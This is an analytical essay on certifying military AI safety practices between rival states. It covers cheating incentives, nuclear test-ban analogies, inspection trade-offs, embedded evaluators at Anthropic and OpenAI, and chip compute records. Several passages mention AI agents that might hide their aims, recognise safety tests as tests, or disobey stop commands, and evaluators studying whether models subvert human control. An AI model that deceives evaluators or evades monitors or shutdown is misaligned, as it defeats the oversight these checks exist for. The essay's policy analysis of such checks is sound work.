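### Would China sign and cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue that an agreement with China would fail for a simpler reason: "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that courts and laws would make American companies and officials obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China did. They add that China lags in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from an agreement that slowed everyone else down. They compare China's expected conduct to Germany's under the Treaty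 of Versailles and to the Soviet Union's record on arms control.

Their evidence about China is indirect, since they infer what its leaders would do about AI mainly from its conduct under trade agreements, and they treat the leaders' intentions as known. But the argument doesn't require bad intentions, because any government would be tempted to cheat if its country were behind and its courts and press couldn't expose it. A country that is behind gives up more by slowing down, which raises k, and courts and a press that can't expose the government lower q.

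The argument applies much better to limits on capability than to safety practices that are easy to adopt. China would gain no ground on the United States if American armed forces kept better logs of what their AI agents did. It would also gain little by faking its own logs, because its commanders need to know why an agent misbehaved too. China's ruling party puts great weight on control, so it has its own reasons to fear AI that it can't control. But if its leaders thought Americans had made up the danger, they might fake even the easy practices.

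American law also gives weaker protection than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. The Pentagon can waive parts of its directive on autonomous weapons, so an American certificate based on that directive would give China little legal assurance.

The Soviet record is also more mixed than they allow. The Soviet Union cheated on a massive scale under the biological weapons treaty, which provided for no routine inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which required inspections, it destroyed its missiles while American inspectors watched. Those inspections ended in 2001, and Russia later broke the treaty with a new missile, a violation that Costlow blames for the treaty's collapse. This is roughly what the model predicts for a practice with a high k when q is high and then falls. It suggests that a state that refuses inspection of its AI programme would also misreport safety practices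 with a high k.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips and keep the United States ahead. Even if that policy works, it has a drawback for safety, because an army that is short of chips gives up more when it uses some of them for monitors or any other safety practice that needs computing power. The restrictions may weaken China's AI but also make its safety certificates less believable.

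### Safety tests under a nuclear test ban

A safety label can also provide cover for capability work without anyone telling an outright lie. Nuclear powers argued about this for decades when discussing whether a nuclear test ban should allow safety tests.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. American scientists then began to worry that some warheads might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosive at a single point. President Eisenhower secretly allowed Los Alamos to investigate. In 1960 and 1961 the laboratory carried out about 35 experiments using real weapon designs but too little plutonium for a large explosion. In each, the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. The government decided that these experiments did not count as nuclear tests, and the public did not learn the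 details until the 1980s.

The safety concern was genuine, but the Soviet government had only American assurances that the pause was real. If it had found out about the experiments, it could not have been sure that safety was their only purpose.

The argument returned after the Cold War. In 1992 Congress ordered a nine-month pause in nuclear testing, then allowed at most 15 tests before a permanent end to testing in 1996. Most of those tests were to be for safety. Supporters could point to warheads such as the W88, which needed new tests before engineers could fit it with a safer explosive. Opponents replied that testing how a warhead behaves in an accident also teaches designers how it behaves in use. Seismologists in another country might detect the explosion, but they couldn't tell what its designers wanted to learn. President Clinton extended the pause in 1993, and the United States never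 carried out the 15 tests.

When negotiations on a worldwide ban on nuclear tests began, the nuclear powers wanted to keep some small tests but preferred different limits. The United States reportedly wanted to allow explosions equivalent to four pounds of TNT, Britain about 100 pounds, Russia about ten tons and France a few hundred tons. A four-pound test can help show whether a warhead is safe in an accident. A test of several hundred tons can also help designers check a new weapon. All of these governments could say their tests were for keeping weapons safe and reliable, so describing a test that way did not limit what they could learn from it.

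In August 1995 Clinton decided to seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He relied partly on a study led by Sidney Drell, the physicist whose panel had criticised the W88 five years earlier. The study found that the United States could remain confident in its existing weapons without the small tests. The treaty signed in 1996 makes no exception for safety, though it has never entered into force.

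AI safety research creates the same difficulty. To find out whether an agent could break into a power grid, an army has to build a realistic test grid and help the agent attack it as well as possible. The same results that show the safety staff what to guard against also show the cyber command which attacks work. An agreement that restricted offensive cyber agents but allowed unlimited safety testing would leave room for a large offensive programme. A less scrupulous developer that adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait could similarly abuse its exemption for safety research.

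Negotiators could keep the exception small, as the Americans first proposed for nuclear tests. They might allow safety experiments only on models that an army already has, or cap the computing power those experiments use. An army could still learn something useful for attack, but less than it could from training a new model and calling the work safety research.

They could also refuse any exception, but old faults may then be harder to fix, as with the W88. A strict ban on training new military models could likewise leave armies using old models whose faults researchers could fix only by training replacements.

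## Can safety be certified without revealing or limiting capability?

A state that follows all its safety practices still has to convince its rivals that it does, and the evidence may reveal what its AI can do. A practice is separable in proof only if the state can prove it follows the practice without revealing this. Arms control has often failed because states lacked evidence that would convince a rival without revealing too much.

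### Enough transparency, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that countries keep building weapons, even when an agreed limit would leave both sides richer, because the inspections that could dispel fears of cheating would also reveal too much. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter secret arming, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

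Iraq is one of their main cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government thought the United States would use what inspectors saw to overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, and that failure contributed to the 2003 war.

Their model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Suppose that secret arming costs a state *k* and succeeds with probability λ in any one period. Let *G* be what the state gains if it succeeds, *S* the most that the other side can offer it for complying, and τ the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, an agreement can keep the state honest if

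(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

If k is 1, λ is 30% and S is 10, a gain of 20 requires a 29% chance of detection, and a gain of 30 requires 71%. A gain of only 5 requires no monitoring. By the same reasoning, an army needs little evidence to convince its rivals that it follows a safety practice if it would gain almost nothing by skipping it, and much more if it would gain a lot.

How much inspectors learn by accident depends on which other secrets are in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on turning them into bombs. A few large plants produce the material, and they are hard to disguise. But bombs could be assembled quickly and on a small scale at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see inside those bases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because spies could keep track of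 them, although Japan's cruisers show that spies could count ships more easily than they could determine their weight.

### Does evidence of safety expose less?

Restraint is hard to prove because a government has to show that something doesn't exist. To show that it has no model above an agreed size, it would have to let inspectors into every building that might contain one. Showing that a particular drone is safe is easier, because inspectors only have to examine that drone. This advantage shrinks if the certificate covers all of an army's armed drones, because inspectors then have to check that the army has no others.

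The examination can also avoid the most secret parts. CSET proposes dividing a weapon's software into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which they may not. In an armed drone, the firing system would be in a verification zone, while the operating system and targeting model could stay hidden. Inspectors would assume that anything hidden might be AI and would trace where the firing commands come from. The drone passes if those commands can come only from a human operator, and fails if any could come from the hidden software. A drone can therefore pass without inspectors learning how well it finds tanks.

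They also haven't learned whether the operator has time to think before firing. And the army could change the software after they leave, so CSET suggests recording a *cryptographic hash* of it, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can work out the file from the hash. A national authority could publish the hash of the software it certified and keep the software secret. After an accident, a neutral investigator could check whether the drone had been running the certified version. Until then, other governments would have to trust the authority that it was.

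Other practices need other evidence. The times in this table are rough estimates for an army's AI agents and drones.

| Practice | What the certifier must see | What that reveals about capability | How soon the army could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Network connections and the software that controls them | Which systems the agent works with, but little about its skill | Minutes to days |
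| Human approval | Where commands come from and how long officers take | How many agents the army runs and how fast it can fight | Seconds in software, longer for crews to adapt |
| Deployment gates | The condition, the test results and the release dates | That a new system exists and when it may be ready | One signature, once the system exists |
| Alignment testing | The model, its reasoning, its training records and its behaviour in hard tests | Almost everything | At the model's next update |
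| Monitoring | Which agents the monitors cover and what they flag | What the agents do all day and where nobody is watching | Minutes |
| Shutdown tests | Surprise tests on units that the certifier picks | The rough size of the fleet and how the stop signal reaches it | Hours, with a software update |
| Incident reports | The logs behind the reports | What the agents managed to do when they went wrong | At once, by hiding the next incident |

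Shutdown tests are among the easiest safety practices to prove without revealing much about capability. If a certifier picks 300 of an army's drones at random and all of them obey the stop command, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the fleet would disobey under the same conditions. A rival who reads the result learns that the army has at least 300 drones, but not what they can hit.

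Alignment testing is the hardest to do without revealing capability. If an agent could have seized a rival's network but obeyed an order not to, the test is good evidence both that the agent is obedient and that the army has an agent that can seize networks. If the agent couldn't have seized the network, the result supports only an inability argument, and publishing it would show the rival that the army is weak.

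A rival also has to worry that an army could lift its access limits the day after an inspection. More frequent inspections would shorten the gap between them, but they would also show the rival when the army's routine changes, which an army preparing an attack would especially want to hide.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

The nearest working example of certification without full disclosure is at Anthropic, which in October 2026 began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions.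 Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. It did have a veto over METR's review of its misalignment claims that October.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. A military authority that accepted the same rule could tell other governments almost nothing, since an army's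 most advanced systems are likely to be internal-only.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but by 4 December Apollo was saying that the limits were too narrow for a credible assessment. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

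Even with much better access, METR could produce only uncertain estimates of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although figures nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

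METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR quotes the company as saying it removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue but would also help competitors replicate it. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off thus applies even to a company that invited inspection.

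When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report or the omitted information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might work within one country, but no government can use one to make a rival country's army disclose information.

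Such evaluators may also not be fully independent. Anthropic says they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for the study, but it disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one of its team members, who declined. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capability research. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Cotra, who works with METR, points out that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

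Evaluators with inside access have still published unwelcome findings, including weaknesses in the way OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. A national authority might find this harder, because it would depend on its own government for money, access and permission to publish. But it could copy the companies' terms that let METR, Apollo and Transluce say when restrictions have affected their conclusions. If an authority could say that the army had refused to show it the air-defence tests, other governments would know where the certificate was weakest without learning the test results.

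### What chip records can show

Records from computing hardware depend less on an evaluator's judgement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the defence journal *War on the Rocks*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Data centres would keep records that are hard to alter secretly, and a joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips. Each country could still train what it liked as long as it warned the other first, though the same records could also help enforce a cap on computation.

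The amount of computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed it achieves and the length of the run. Suppose an army has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40% of that in practice. In 90 days they would perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

If an agreement sets the limit at 10²⁶, the army would need about 32,000 such chips to reach it in the same time. A record of which chips ran, and for how long, can therefore be good evidence that a known data centre stayed below the limit. It can't rule out a hidden data centre, so inspectors would also need to know where the country's chips are.

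Chip records are much weaker evidence of safe behaviour. Training with the same 3 × 10²⁵ operations could produce an agent that obeys its commander or one that hides its aims. The records also don't show whether an officer read a request before approving it. Chips could check a hash to confirm that an army is running the exact model its authority tested, but this confirmation is only as reassuring as the test.

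Hardware records are more useful for checking a deployment gate that forbids training before a certain date, or a waiting period before a new model may help with AI research. These are also the safety practices that most directly limit capability. So the best technical evidence a rival can get is mostly about restraint, even when the parties call the practice safety.

Training computation is also imperfect evidence of restraint. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, after two years a run just below the limit can produce a model that would originally have needed nine times as much computation. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run by using more computing power when they answer. He describes training computation as a warning indicator that governments can feasibly monitor, and expects that what they monitor will have to change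 with the technology.

The records also reveal secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how technology with both civilian and military uses complicates arms control. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big and use a lot of power, but the same building may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the army. A monitor checking a training limit could learn how fast a country can assemble computing power and which sites do secret work. Better AI could extract more from the stored records, so a government has to consider what a rival may be able to infer from them in ten years.

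Daley therefore wants monitoring to be *filterable*, meaning the inspected state can check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture that these results would hold against a hostile state.

Even with very good instruments, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments rather than seismologists' findings. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

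### Three ways to write the certificate

A national authority could certify only procedures, confirming, for example, that a separate team reviews every new model, that an officer approves each strike and that crews report malfunctions. This would expose very little, since the army's rules are hardly sensitive. Procedures also matter for safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, and that tests of a finished model can come too late to catch dangers that arise during development.

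But a certificate that procedures were followed does not show that the system is safe. The review team may have used tests that the model could recognise as tests, and the officer may have approved forty strikes in ten minutes.

Certifying results would address this more directly. The authority might report that no drone ignored a stop command in a thousand surprise tests, or that an agent never exceeded its orders in a month of exercises. Other governments would learn something about how the systems behave, but also more about what the systems can do. They still wouldn't know how the systems would behave under conditions the authority didn't test, such as heavy jamming or a real war, or after the next software update.

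An authority could reveal less by publishing only whether a system had passed, but then nobody would know by how much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may well have been true, but a reader could not have told from it whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97, and a rival needs to know that margin when the next model is months away.

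The remaining option is to certify only safety practices that barely reduce capability and to treat the others openly as restraint. The certificate could cover activity logs, protection of model weights, shutdown tests, short incident reports and access limits that would hardly affect the army. A separate declaration of restraint would cover human approval in air defence, long delays to training and limits on automated AI research. Governments would expect others to match these restraints and would demand stronger proof of them, including chip records where they help.

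This is the most promising of the three because it requires strong evidence only where a state has a strong reason to cheat. According to the compliance model, rivals could accept the certificate on fairly weak evidence if the state believes the danger is real. They would also know that the certificate didn't cover the practices the state has a strong reason to skip.

A scheme that covers only declared restraints could leave out the most dangerous systems. If neither of two rivals will declare any restraint on air defence, they may keep good logs for their supply agents but have no agreement about the machines most likely to shoot down an airliner. They could at least see the gap and negotiate about it.

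Someone also has to decide which practices are burdensome. Only the army knows exactly what it gives up, and it could call a burdensome approval step minor to get the step certified on little evidence. Rivals could make a reasonable guess based on how much the same step would hamper their own forces, though the burden may differ for an army with fewer chips or a longer border.

The list would also need regular revision, because a practice that barely limits today's models may hold back better ones. These revisions can themselves reveal capability. If a state moves human approval for network defence from its certificate to its restraint declaration, its rivals can guess that its agents have become good enough to defend the network alone.
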